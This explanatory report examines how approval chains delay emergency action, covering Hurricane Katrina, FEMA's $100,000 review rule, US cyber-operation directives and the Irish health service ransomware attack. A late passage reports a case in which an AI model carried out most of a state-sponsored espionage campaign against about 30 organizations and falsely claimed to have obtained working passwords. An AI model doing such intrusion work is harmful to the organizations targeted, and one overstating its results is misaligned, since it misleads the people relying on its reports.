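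Some commanders relied on rules written for other purposes. Honoré moved a headquarters team to Mississippi under the ordinary authority to train at another base and called the trip "Exercise Katrina". The Navy sent the helicopter carrier *Bataan* in behind the storm, and a liaison officer soon reported that people at Homeland Security were "hopping mad" that the ship had moved without evident legal authority. The Pentagon had to promise that *Bataan* would not take part in the response without a proper request. Its aircraft later rescued, evacuated or transported more than 2,000 people.

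Because troops moved first, Northern Command lost track of its own forces. Rowe said the blank check had resulted in a "wide open barn door". The President ordered 7,200 troops to the coast and 8,800 went, many of them because Honoré had asked fellow generals directly for help. Rowe complained to Honoré by email about "unexplained marines" and units sent as favors between friends. Paratroopers moved into a part of New Orleans that the Guard was already patrolling. The Marines from the West Coast had so little to do that by the end they were picking up sticks in people's yards. Northern Command sent a team of 38 under another general to work out who was where.

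The Department of Defense Inspector General reports that it took weeks to account for everyone, and that units sent on spoken orders were the hardest to trace. Northern Command's first dozen amendments to its orders also didn't say which FEMA request they served or how much a unit could spend. Three services could each have treated the whole $1 billion for supplies as their own, though the department billed or planned to bill FEMA for only $118 million. Two years later, the Navy was still waiting for about $4.8 million for equipment it had bought or repaired without telling FEMA.

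Skipping the review may also have wasted money. The Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer arm of the Air Force, could have flown many of the Air Force's missions at about $126 an hour instead of about $3,000, and a reviewer with a proper definition of "appropriateness" might have caught this.

These problems were minor compared with leaving people stranded on roofs, and most of them came from missing information. England's order allowed commanders to move without a written order but required them to coordinate with Northern Command, and some did not. A call on departure with the unit's name, size and destination would have taken minutes. A similar gap in the Coast Guard's rescues did more harm. Its crews set people down on dry ground and left to rescue others, but did not systematically tell local authorities where the survivors were. Some survivors then spent long periods there without food, water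 or shelter.

### Why the approval times are incomplete

Five waits are limited evidence for judging a process that handled far more requests. The Department of Defense Inspector General counted 121 mission assignments to the department and 189 amendments to them, worth more than $2 billion. The Senate committee counted 93 requests for specific military help, a difference that may reflect how each defined a request.

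A full list of approval times would need a reliable date for each request and signature. The auditors found missing documents, coordination forms with missing signatures, and signature dates that did not match the required signing order. Four offices had kept their own spreadsheets by hand, but none listed all 121 assignments, and two had only slightly more than half of the amendments.

The blank check probably explains some of the odd dates. When a commander acts on a spoken order and the forms follow, the date on a form shows when someone completed the paperwork. The billion-dollar request had a short lag of this kind, since the Secretary agreed on Friday and the department finished the paperwork on Saturday. Calculating delays from the signature dates would overstate the wait for such requests. The informal refusals that FEMA describes would bias the result in the other direction, because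 they left no forms.

### Permission in advance

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 lets the President send federal help without a specific request from a state when necessary to save lives, prevent suffering or limit severe damage. Federal officials must notify the state and coordinate with it, but may not delay the help to do so. The act also required FEMA to write standard requests with other agencies ahead of time.

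The federal disaster plan in force during Katrina had an annex for catastrophes that let officials suspend the usual request procedures and send critical supplies before fully coordinating with the states. Officials did not invoke it. *A Failure of Initiative* concludes that even if they had, the annex would have delayed the active-duty military, because it relied on state and local commanders to fit federal forces into the response.

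By 2008 FEMA and the Pentagon had agreed on 26 pre-scripted requests for things like helicopters, temporary medical facilities and mobilization centers. Each is a template with a mission statement and a dollar amount. The templates make requests faster to write but don't reduce the number of approvers, and the Secretary still has to approve each request before forces deploy. A template might have saved much of the day that officials spent wording the billion-dollar request, but the request would still have needed the decision that the Secretary made on Friday evening.

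Standing orders go further, because they are a form of pre-authorization. The Pentagon had tried a small version ten days before Katrina. On August 19, 2005, the Secretary authorized Northern Command to send defense coordinating officers to threatened states and to open military bases to FEMA for the rest of the hurricane season. Previously someone had to find the Secretary for each decision, "whether he's in China or wherever", as one liaison officer put it to the Senate committee. A broader standing order followed in April 2006, and a revision in 2007 sorted forces into three tiers:

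- For forces already assigned to a regional commander such as the head of Northern Command, the commander can put them on standby. Once the commander has notified the chairman and the Secretary, they can deploy, and they can start work when there is an approved request.
- For certain forces belonging to other commands, the commander can arrange a 24-hour standby of up to seven days after notifying the Joint Staff and the Secretary, and can use them after validating and approving a request.
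- For the forces a very large disaster would need, the commander can ask for them before any civilian agency does, but the Secretary must approve even the standby.

The time saved is therefore greatest for small and medium-sized disasters. For a storm on Katrina's scale, the commander no longer has to wait for FEMA to ask, which removes one cause of Tuesday morning's silence, but still needs the Secretary's approval to get the largest forces ready.

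The best evidence that standing orders save time comes from Katrina. The August order covered FEMA's requests for two staging bases and for coordinating officers, so Northern Command granted them on its own authority. The officers set out on Saturday, before their formal orders arrived. The order did not cover the request for transport, which took a day. The comparison rests on only a handful of requests, and officers and staging space are easier to provide than aircraft, which may explain some of the difference.

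Evidence from later storms is scarcer. The Department of Defense Inspector General judged that placing a full-time defense coordinating officer in each of FEMA's ten regions had worked well, and many officials called it the most important change since Katrina. But the audit does not report approval times that could be compared with those of 2005. A new system for managing the money had been used during Hurricane Dean in 2007 but not in a disaster on Katrina's scale. Some officials also told the auditors that the exercises were set up to succeed, because participants knew the extent of the damage in advance and could put their forces in place before the exercise began.

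## One overloaded approver: FEMA's $100,000 rule

After Katrina, Congress gave FEMA more freedom to act on its own. On June 11, 2025, Secretary of Homeland Security Kristi Noem reduced that freedom by requiring her personal approval for every grant or contract above $100,000 in her department, which includes FEMA. The existing reviews stayed in place, so her directive added another layer of approval.

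The rule is evidence about adding a single approver rather than a committee, because nobody had to agree with Noem at the last step. Other people did have to sign before her, though. The Fiscal Times' *Noem's Spending Reviews Have Delayed Disaster Aid* (2026) cites ProPublica's reporting that a series of political appointees initialed a routing sheet before a contract reached her. The natural comparison is with the earlier practice, under which FEMA's own administrator could approve large expenditures, as former administrator Deanne Criswell explained in NPR's *Federal records contradict what FEMA leader told Congress about Texas flood response* (2025).

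### The leaked tracker

Most of the evidence on waiting times comes from a March 2026 report by the Senate Homeland Security Committee minority staff, who analyzed an internal tracker that whistleblowers gave them. The tracker listed 1,062 FEMA spending requests up to September 8, 2025. By then Noem had approved about 13% of them, after three weeks on average. Requests related to the July floods in Texas took 12 days on average. The staff counted 1,034 requests as delayed or still pending.

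The three-week average understates the wait because it leaves out every unanswered request. A request sent on August 25 could enter the average only if Noem approved it within two weeks. Suppose FEMA had sent 100 requests on one day, and eight weeks later Noem had approved 13 after an average of three weeks while 87 were still waiting. The average for the approved requests would be three weeks, but the average wait for all 100 would already be more than seven weeks.

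By a rough estimate from the tracker, FEMA sent about 12 requests a day and received fewer than two approvals. At that rate of approval, the roughly 920 pending requests would have taken about 20 months to clear even if FEMA had sent no more.

Similar requests could wait different lengths of time. On July 15 FEMA asked for more housing inspections after spring storms in several states. Noem approved Arkansas's on August 2 and Mississippi's on August 3, but Missouri's took more than a month. Some requests passed their deadlines without approval. FEMA needed guards for its sites in Florida by July 25 and got approval on July 31. It wanted money for crisis counseling in Kentucky by August 14 and still had no answer on September 8.

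The department disputed this account. WBRZ's *$900 million in FEMA funding allegedly awaits Homeland Security Kristi Noem's approval* quoted a FEMA spokesperson as saying that Noem had reviewed more than 5,000 contracts, all within 24 hours, and that her reviews had saved $10.7 billion. The 24-hour claim and the three-week average may both be true if the 24 hours are counted from when a request reached Noem. The tracker counts from when FEMA submits a request, so its average includes the wait for the appointees' signatures. If Noem did answer within a day, most of the delay came from the offices below her, and a faster secretary would have saved little time. However, the directive allowed her at least five days.

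The minority staff are Democrats who were investigating a Republican secretary, and they relied on leaked data. They don't say how long a request had to wait before they called it delayed, and their total of 1,034 apparently includes all pending requests, however recent. The tracker also had an entry for unemployment aid in Kentucky with no submission date or named disaster. If the tracker also omitted some approvals, the real process was faster than it suggests.

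It is also unclear how long approval took before the rule. A former senior department official told GovCIO Media & Research (*DHS Secretary Touts New Contract Review Policy*, 2026) that FEMA contracts typically took two to three days and that the extra layer doubled or tripled this. That would mean nine days at most, far below the tracker's average. The minority staff cite a New York Times report that a process that once took a few weeks had come to take months. The extra layer almost certainly slowed approvals, but these accounts differ too widely to establish by how much.

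### The Texas floods

The rule was three weeks old when flash floods struck central Texas early on July 4, 2025, and killed 138 people. FEMA needed Noem's approval for its search-and-rescue crews and for the contractors who answered its helpline.

| Date | Search and rescue | Helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 3 | | FEMA sends the department the contract renewal |
| Friday, July 4 | The river floods; searchers find the last known survivors | |
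| Saturday, July 5 | The governor asks for federal aid in the evening | The contractors' funding lapses |
| Sunday, July 6 | The President declares a major disaster | FEMA files paperwork saying that the funding has lapsed |
| Monday, July 7 | Noem approves the crews | Callers face waits of about an hour |
| Tuesday, July 8 | Three crews arrive | |
| Thursday, July 10 | | FEMA's acting head writes to Noem, who approves the money that day |

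From July 6 to July 10, FEMA answered just over 15,000 of about 55,000 calls. FEMA was partly responsible for the delay. Funding for the contractors lasted 30 days at a time, and Criswell told NPR that FEMA should have requested the renewal long before it expired. A request sent two days before the lapse was too late, because the review could take five days. David Richardson, FEMA's acting administrator, did not write to Noem until July 10, and NPR could not establish whether either of them had known about the lapse earlier. This sequence is consistent with a request that stalled before it reached Noem.

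FEMA officials gave a different explanation in *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, a 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. They said the agency was unprepared for the surge because it had halved its extra call staff earlier in 2025, when fewer people were calling. That may explain some of the missed calls, but it doesn't explain why the helpline answered fewer calls as demand rose. On July 5 it answered 3,018 of 3,027 calls, according to *FEMA Didn't Answer Thousands of Calls From Flood Survivors, Documents Show*, a New York Times article reposted by Reader Supported News. On July 7 it missed roughly 13,800 of 16,400, according to GAO data reported in Frank (2026), *FEMA said it answered the phone during the Texas floods*, which means it answered only about 2,600. The lapse in funding is the most likely reason for the drop.

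The harm is harder to measure. Callers wanted money for food and clothing or help with temporary housing, so a missed call could mean days of hardship. But about 70% of applicants use FEMA's website, and the agency says it gave priority to people registering for the first time. It told Congress it had answered 82.1% of those calls on July 7. Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, told Frank he did not believe this was possible, but it is if no more than about 3,200 of the day's 16,400 calls came from people registering. That may be plausible, since the floods had led to only 10,645 applications by the end of September. FEMA declined to give the number of registration calls, so nobody outside the agency can check the claim.

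### What the rescue delay cost

In the past, FEMA would have moved rescue crews closer to the flood before the state asked for them. Four agency officials told Cohen and Williams that the new rule had created bureaucratic obstacles (*FEMA's response to Texas flood slowed by Noem's cost controls*). Multiple sources told them that Noem did not authorize the crews until more than 72 hours after the flooding began. Texas had also asked for aerial images to help the search, and that contract also had to wait for her approval.

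The 72 hours can't all count as authorization delay. The minority staff give no submission date for the rescue request, and the governor did not formally request federal aid until Saturday evening. In Associated Press' *FEMA chief rejects criticism, calls Texas floods response 'a model'* (2025), Richardson denied that the rule had delayed the crews and said that additional support came within 24 hours of a request. His denial is hard to reconcile with a department spokesperson's comments after the head of FEMA's search-and-rescue program resigned. The spokesperson mocked him for leaving over the department's refusal to "hastily approve" a deployment contract.

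Former and current FEMA employees also blamed the spending limit for the delay in interviews for Sacks and Natanson's *Budget limits at DHS delayed FEMA's Texas deployment, officials say*. FEMA deployed specialized crews within 48 hours of the 2023 Maui wildfires, which also came without warning. At that speed, crews would have reached Texas on Sunday instead of Tuesday.

People may survive for days under rubble after an earthquake, so two days can determine who lives. In a flash flood, fast water can drown someone within minutes, and people who reach a roof or a tree are comparatively easy to see.

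An expert interviewed by the Texas Tribune said each passing day greatly reduced the chance of finding anyone alive. Officials said on Tuesday, July 8, that searchers had found no survivors since Friday, although Texas had deployed more than 2,100 people from 20 state agencies. Richardson said the Coast Guard and a Texas-based FEMA task force were also there from July 4. The list of missing people in Kerr County, the worst-hit county, later fell from 160 to three, mostly because people turned out to be safe, according to Denver7's *From 160 to 3*.

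The wait for the crews therefore probably caused few deaths, if any. More crews might have saved people on Friday, but only if they had already been close to the river when it rose. FEMA had supplies and staff ready before Hurricane Beryl in 2024, but forecasters can see a hurricane coming days ahead. It is unknown whether the agency would have sent crews ahead of an overnight flash flood even under the old rules.

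When Noem approved the crews on Monday, nobody knew that most of the missing would turn out to be safe or dead. As at Oroville, the risk officials could see at the time is a better basis for judging the rule than the outcome. The same wait after a building collapse could have killed people.

The rule was also not the only reason for FEMA's small presence in Texas. When the floods began, only 15% of the agency's incident management workforce was available, according to GAO.

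### Contracts for $99,999

The threshold changed how officials wrote contracts. The minority staff cite the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which found that the number of department contracts priced at $99,999 rose steeply after the directive. The immigration service gave Palantir, a data company, a contract for $99,999.99. Contracts like these avoid both the wait and the review, and splitting a large job into small contracts would create more work for everyone.

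FEMA also assigned a team to build a new application for processing approval requests under the rule. In Texas, rescue crews at first had only one-week contracts, although such searches usually take several weeks. Sacks and Natanson do not say whether the rule was the reason. If it was, each extension would have added another request to the queue.

A backlog also lets the approver choose whose request goes first. The minority staff repeat a ProPublica report that Noem sped up more than $11 million in funding to restore a pier in Naples, Florida, after a major donor contacted her. Noem defended the reviews as a way to find fraud and theft in contracts. But if one person can delay a thousand requests and speed up another, the rule creates an opening for the kind of abuse that a second approver is supposed to prevent.

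### After the rule ended

President Trump fired Noem in March 2026. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded the rule on April 1, when about $2.2 billion in recovery and mitigation money was in the department's approval queue, according to the Associated Press' *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (Sommer, 2026) found from internal documents that FEMA still owed communities almost $10 billion nine days later. If the two figures are comparable, the queue held less than a quarter of the money owed. The backlog had exceeded $14 billion before FEMA released over $5 billion in late February.

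Much of the remaining delay had other causes. Congress had let the department's funding lapse on February 14, and FEMA then restricted long-term recovery spending to save money for emergencies. It had already done this ten times since 2003, according to *FEMA allots $5B in disaster aid* (Frank and Scholtes, 2026). The agency had also lost thousands of employees. A project to protect homes in El Dorado County, California, from wildfire had been waiting since February 2025, four months before Noem's directive, for FEMA to approve an environmental review.

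Some of the slowness may have been deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that the administration appeared to be delaying reimbursements to make the disaster fund last until the end of September 2025. If so, giving Noem more staff or fewer requests would not have sped up those payments. Deliberate delay is a less convincing explanation for the delays to guards and to lodging for FEMA's own teams, because the agency needed both to keep working.

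Noem told Congress in March that FEMA was paying out money twice as fast as ever and that she reviewed contracts but not grants, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers criticize Kristi Noem over delayed FEMA decisions* (2026). Her directive explicitly covered grants, and FEMA's own reports show payments slowing from June 2025, the month she issued it.

The best test of the rule would be to compare approval times before and after April 2026, but neither FEMA nor Congress appears to have published them. The available evidence is anecdotal. Senator Ted Budd credited Mullin's first two weeks with $134 million for western North Carolina. But on May 6, Senator Welch's office (2026) still listed 108 pending buyouts of flooded homes in Vermont, worth more than $35 million.

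### Waiting for the president

The president is another single approver, for whom there is a longer record. A governor or tribal leader must ask the president for a major disaster declaration, which opens the way to most federal aid. The Associated Press analyzed these requests back to 1989, and ABC News' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid, denying Democratic states more* (2026) reports the results.

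| President | Average wait for approval | Approvals that took a month or more |
|---|---|---|
| George H.W. Bush to Obama | Under two weeks | Fewer than 10% |
| Trump's first term and Biden | About three weeks | About a quarter |
| Trump's second term | A month and a half | 70% |

The average wait more than tripled even though one person always made the decision, so the number of approvers can't explain the change. The White House says Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than earlier administrations did. Like the average from Noem's tracker, these averages cover only approvals, so they leave out pending requests and the more than two dozen that Trump has denied in his second term.

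The figures also leave out the weeks that states may spend inspecting damage before they request a declaration. Including that time, the total wait was often more than two months. The delays mostly harm recovery, because local and state rescuers start work without a declaration, and the federal government can issue one verbally in an extreme crisis. The president can also approve requests quickly. Texas received its declaration the day after the governor asked, but Missouri waited a month that year, and one of its congressmen said his constituents were frustrated by how long it took to get temporary housing and debris removal.

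## Cyber operations: agencies that must agree and defenders who must ask first

One person, the president, decides on a disaster declaration, but for most of the 2010s, several departments had to agree to a US cyber operation against a foreign network, and any of them could delay it. Defenders can face similar delays. Someone who finds an intruder in a hospital's computers may need permission to disconnect the machines, and the intruder keeps working in the meantime. Defenders' delays are better documented, because governments keep their own operations secret but sometimes publish inquiries into the attacks they suffer.

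### From consensus to delegation

President Obama set the rules for cyber operations in a 2012 directive known as PPD-20. It is still classified, but Edward Snowden's leaks made it public in 2013. The directive, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, mainly covers operations that disrupt, alter or destroy something on computers outside the government's own networks. Spying largely remained under existing procedures.

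Policy questions about a proposed operation went first to a working group. If the agencies could not settle them there, they took them to an interagency policy committee, then to the Deputies Committee of second-ranking officials, and finally to the Principals Committee of cabinet members. An operation likely to cause deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States also needed the president's specific approval.

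In *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology*, Corn draws on his time as chief lawyer of Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. He writes that deliberations took months to years, and quotes a Joint Staff general's complaint that "anyone could stop the process at any point". An agency could leave a question unresolved and so delay an operation without refusing it, and no one had to answer for the decision. Corn allows that some objections were genuine, though he also suspects turf wars.

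The directive was less strict than that account implies. It sent unresolved questions up the chain, not necessarily every operation, and it told the committees to make their decisions broad enough to guide later proposals of the same kind. One slow decision could therefore have served as pre-authorization for many similar operations. Corn's account suggests that this seldom happened, but nobody has published how many proposals reached the committees or how high up the chain they went.

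PPD-20's emergency exception let the defense secretary or another agency head act against an imminent threat or ongoing attack without waiting for the president, if the action was necessary to prevent deaths or major damage to the country's essential functions. The action had to be nonlethal, limited to what the threat required and unlikely to have significant consequences. If there was no time to consult other agencies, the official could notify them afterwards. The long waits therefore mostly affected operations that the government had chosen to start, where the harm from another week's delay was harder to see.

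In August 2018, President Trump replaced PPD-20 with NSPM-13, whose text remains secret. It lets the president delegate defined powers to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations, and the department that receives the power runs the consultation itself. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining why or telling the White House. Other agencies could still object but could no longer block an operation, though some decisions stayed with the president.

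The change was hard to negotiate. John Bolton, the national security adviser at the time, blamed both sides in his memoir, which is quoted in CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*. He wrote that Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies wanted a "stranglehold" on the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon wanted no oversight from anyone, including the White House.

The Biden administration reviewed the policy in 2022. General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, warned Congress that significant changes could affect the command's work, The Record reported. The changes made in May were modest. The State Department gained more say over whether to warn a third country before Cyber Command entered its networks. The Pentagon also had to explain to State and the White House why it was going ahead over an objection, which takes far less time than seeking consensus.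 Corn still objected, telling CyberScoop that case-by-case decisions at the White House would defeat the purpose of delegating.

By December 2025 the second Trump administration was preparing to rewrite the rules again, according to PYMNTS's *White House Prepares Overhaul of U.S. Cyber Rules* (2025). DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* lists NSPM-13 among the policies under review. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the current commander said the national cyber strategy that followed gives "additional operational latitude". He did not say which approvals, if any, it removed.

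### Two directors for the companies

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of August 12, lets vetted American firms break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. These firms face a stricter rule than the military does. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, run the program and must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law.

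It is unclear whether each operation needs two signatures. One clause lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other director. Another requires both directors to review every package and approve it in writing. The workflow must also check for conflicts with the State, Treasury and War departments and the intelligence agencies, under a classified annex. The arrangement resembles NSPM-13 if those agencies can only raise concerns, but is closer to PPD-20 if they can block an operation.

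The memorandum allows 60 days for writing the procedures but sets no deadline for deciding on an operation. It calls for standard templates and, where appropriate, automation, which should make requests quicker to prepare. But companies may propose as many operations as they like, and easier proposals mean more for the same two directors to decide on, so they could become a bottleneck like the one at FEMA. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), advised clients that how the approvals would work in practice "remains to be seen". CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* found that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether the effort succeeds.

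### Whether delegation saved time

Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, made the strongest official claim for NSPM-13. At an April 2025 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), he said the policy had increased the command's ability to execute cyber operations "tenfold". He was answering a senator who had just praised the policy and asked how successful it had been. He gave no starting figure, and "ability" could refer to the number of operations, their speed or their difficulty.

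The published counts look more solid. Cyber Command carried out over 6,000 successful operations in 2024, roughly 25% more than the year before, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* (2025). In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), Rudd put the 2025 total at more than 8,000 missions, another 25% increase.

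These counts provide almost no evidence about approvals. NSPM-13 had been in force since 2018, so a rule change can't explain why 2025 was busier than 2024. If anything, the growth is weak evidence against the warnings of 2022, because it came after the Biden administration had tightened the policy. Measuring the effect of delegation would require counts from before and after August 2018, which are classified.

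It is also unclear what the command is counting, since one year's figure is for "successful operations" and the next year's is for "missions". They may be the same thing, as 8,000 is 25% more than 6,400, but Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) notes that Rudd did not elaborate. Corn (2021) counted "dozens" of operations against foreign cyber and influence threats under the new policy. A total in the thousands presumably includes much routine and defensive work that never needed a White House committee. Even "hunt forward" missions, in which teams look for intruders on an ally's networks at the ally's invitation, numbered only a little over two dozen in 2025.

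Demand and resources grew as well. The command supported US operations in Venezuela in 2025 and early 2026, Rudd reported improved staffing and training of its teams, and AI pilot projects had begun to affect operations. Any of these could have raised the count even if each approval took as long as before.

The 2018 midterm elections may be the best single piece of evidence. Cyber Command ran operations to protect them within three months of NSPM-13, and a process lasting months to years could easily have missed the fixed deadline of an election. But the policy wasn't the only change. Chesney (2018), in *Offensive Cyber Operations and the Interagency Process*, points out that Congress had just tried, through a new defense law, to settle a long-running dispute over whether such operations counted as covert action. Lawyers had used that dispute to raise objections during reviews, so some of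 the time saved may be due to the law.

Even so, delegation very likely made approvals faster. Former officials on both sides of the argument describe it that way, and defenders of interagency review told CyberScoop that the benefits of review outweighed any slowdown. The amount of time saved is unknown, because nobody outside the government has the median time from a finished proposal to permission for similar operations under each policy.

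### What the review protected

Attacking a computer can ruin its value as a source of intelligence. If the National Security Agency, the main US electronic spying agency, is already reading an enemy's messages on a server, wiping that server ends that access and may reveal how the agency got in. Chesney treats this as the recurring conflict in these reviews. A delayed attack can usually still go ahead unless the target has moved, but the agency may never regain lost access.

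The target's server may also be in a country uninvolved in the dispute. PPD-20 generally required that country's consent, with exceptions for self-defense, military actions the president had approved, and other cases where the president decided an exception was necessary. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that reviewers should also consider precedent, because other countries can claim a right to do whatever the United States does. He would involve more senior people as an operation's diplomatic risk and destructiveness rise, which still allows fast approval for less risky operations. Lin similarly argues that most cyber operations have effects too small to involve the president, but that one that could affect an adversary's nuclear command system always should.

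The United States has partly avoided the conflict over intelligence by having the head of Cyber Command also direct the National Security Agency. One officer can then weigh an attack against the intelligence access it would lose, instead of two agencies arguing over it. Rudd credits this arrangement with letting him decide at "the speed of war". But Chesney (2018), in *Should Interagency Vetting of Defense Department Cyber Operations Be Reduced?*, reports that some commanders fighting the Islamic State thought the officer in this dual role favored intelligence collection too often.

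### Two operations that waited

The fight against the Islamic State's media produced the best-known dispute under PPD-20. In May 2016 Cyber Command set up a task force against the group, and in November it launched Operation Glowing Symphony. Its operators used stolen passwords to lock the group's media workers out of their accounts and delete their material. Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that officials had argued beforehand about whether to warn allied governments when the servers were in their countries. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to warn them, for fear of losing their cooperation, while Pentagon officials thought they could go ahead without notice.

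Six months passed between the creation of the task force and the operation, but much of that was preparation, because the team had to find the accounts on which the media network depended and get into them unnoticed. No public document shows how many weeks the dispute added. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, complained in his 2017 essay *A Lasting Defeat* that intelligence agencies tended to delay or block useful cyber tools. He also wrote that Cyber Command had produced few of them, so faster approval would have made few more available.

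The harm caused by the wait is equally hard to measure. Propaganda does its harm steadily, so each extra week gave the group another week of recruiting videos. Officers told NPR in 2019 that the operation had greatly weakened the media network, but some officials had told Nakashima that the group soon restored material elsewhere. If the damage was temporary, an earlier start would have interrupted the propaganda sooner, but only for about as long.

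On July 2, 2021, the Russian-speaking criminal group REvil used Kaseya's software to encrypt the files of up to 1,500 businesses. The Swedish grocery chain Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 stores. The FBI had got into the group's servers and obtained a key that could unlock the files, but Kaseya did not receive it until July 21. Ellen Nakashima and Rachel Lerman reported in the Washington Post that September that the FBI had held back the key for almost three weeks, with the agreement of other agencies, because it was planning an operation against REvil and didn't want to alert the group.

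The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the Senate that the agencies made such decisions jointly and that the work took time. He said the government has to test a key before handing it out, since a faulty tool could damage files or carry malicious code. The security firm Emsisoft, which built the final tool for Kaseya, told the Post that it needed about ten minutes once it had the key, so testing was probably a small part of the delay.

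Joint deliberation delayed the key by at most 19 days, the whole period from attack to handover. Much of the delay came from a deliberate choice to put the operation first, and the FBI might have made the same choice alone. The choice turned out badly because REvil's sites went offline on July 13, before the operation could begin. After that, the fear of alerting the group was a much weaker reason to withhold the key, but the handover took another eight days. Those eight days are the part most likely to reflect slow agreement, although officials may have expected the group to return, as it did in September.

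The delay harmed victims most at the start. A business that had rebuilt its computers by hand in the first week had little use for the decryption key in the third. A government assessment had found the damage less severe than feared, so the agencies saw less harm in waiting than a company locked out of its records did.

### Ireland's health service

On the defenders' side, one of the fullest public timelines is of the May 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health system. The consultancy PwC reconstructed it in *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board.

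| Date in 2021 | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| March 18 | An employee opens an infected spreadsheet | Intrusion |
| March 31 | Antivirus software detects two common hacking tools on that computer | Alert |
| May 7 | The intruders reach the HSE's servers | Spread |
| May 13 | A security supplier emails the HSE about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and staff have servers restarted | Escalation |
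| May 14, early hours | The intruders encrypt files, and the HSE switches off all its systems and disconnects the health network from the internet | Decision and disconnection |

The HSE shut down its national network within hours of the first reports of locked computers, before most of its staff had arrived for work. But the shutdown came 44 days after the first alert. For nearly all of that time nobody had asked for permission to act, so by the definitions used for the water main, the HSE lost those weeks in noticing the problem.

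Authority still played a part. The antivirus program on the first computer was set to monitor, so it recorded the hacking tools without blocking them. In effect, the HSE had not authorized it to block them, and no one acted on the alert. PwC also found that no single executive or manager was responsible for cybersecurity, which left no clear person at the end of the escalation chain. The alerts went to teams that could restart a server but did not open an investigation.

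Disconnecting became more disruptive each week. On March 31 it would have meant taking away one employee's computer, a decision a junior technician could reasonably have made alone. The May 14 disconnection needed the head of the organization. It cut off email, patient records and many phone lines across the country, and hospitals went back to paper and canceled appointments. The criminals handed over a decryption key on May 20, but the HSE was still restoring systems in September.

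At the Department of Health, which the same group attacked that week, security tools and staff stopped the ransomware before it could do similar damage. This suggests that the warning signs were good enough to act on, although the comparison is imperfect because the department is far smaller and runs no hospitals.

### How fast intruders move

The intruders in the Irish case took 50 days to get from the first computer to the HSE's servers. Recent intrusions have been much faster. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* measured "breakout time", which runs from an intruder's first foothold to the move to another machine. It put the average for criminal intruders in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Unit 42, the response team of Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated reached data theft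 within 72 minutes, compared with 285 a year earlier.

Both companies sell tools and services for responding to attacks, so they profit when customers worry about speed. Their figures also come from their own customers and cases, and headlines tend to feature the fastest ones. Still, both sets of figures show the same trend, and government officials' testimony agrees. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told Congress that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber operations, though she gave no timings.

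The most detailed public account of an AI-run attack comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, at times making several requests a second. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defense, and only it could see the full logs.

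The attackers also required human approval at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to let the model move from scouting a network to breaking in, or to decide what data to take. One operator's quick approval at these points evidently did not slow the attackers much, but a defender who needs two signatures for every step is in a worse position.

If an approver takes an hour to reply on average, as in the earlier illustration, one named approver would answer within 29 minutes only 38% of the time, and three approvers asked in turn would all answer within that time about 1% of the time. Real approvers are probably slower during an attack, because intruders choose when to strike. Sophos, another seller of response services, found in its 2025 review of cases that criminals launched 83% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. The attackers in Ireland launched theirs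 in the early hours of a Friday.

Comparing approval times with breakout times can exaggerate the problem. An intruder who reaches a second machine in half an hour may need days more to find valuable data or disable the backups. An approver who takes an hour can still prevent most of the damage if the alert comes early. The HSE would have had more than five weeks between the first alert and the intruders reaching its servers.

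### Disconnecting first and asking afterwards

Many organizations now authorize software in advance to isolate a suspicious machine immediately. The software blocks the machine's network traffic except a connection to the security team, who can then investigate remotely and restore access if the alarm was false.

Microsoft offers the broadest evidence that automatic isolation works. Its *Digital Defense Report 2024* found that customers faced 2.75 times as many ransomware-linked intrusions as a year earlier, while the share that reached the encryption stage had fallen threefold over two years. Microsoft partly credits its automatic isolation for this fall, but it sells that product, other defenses improved over the same period, and there was no comparison group. In over 90% of the cases that did reach the ransom stage, the intruders had used devices that the organization did not manage, so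 its software could not isolate them.

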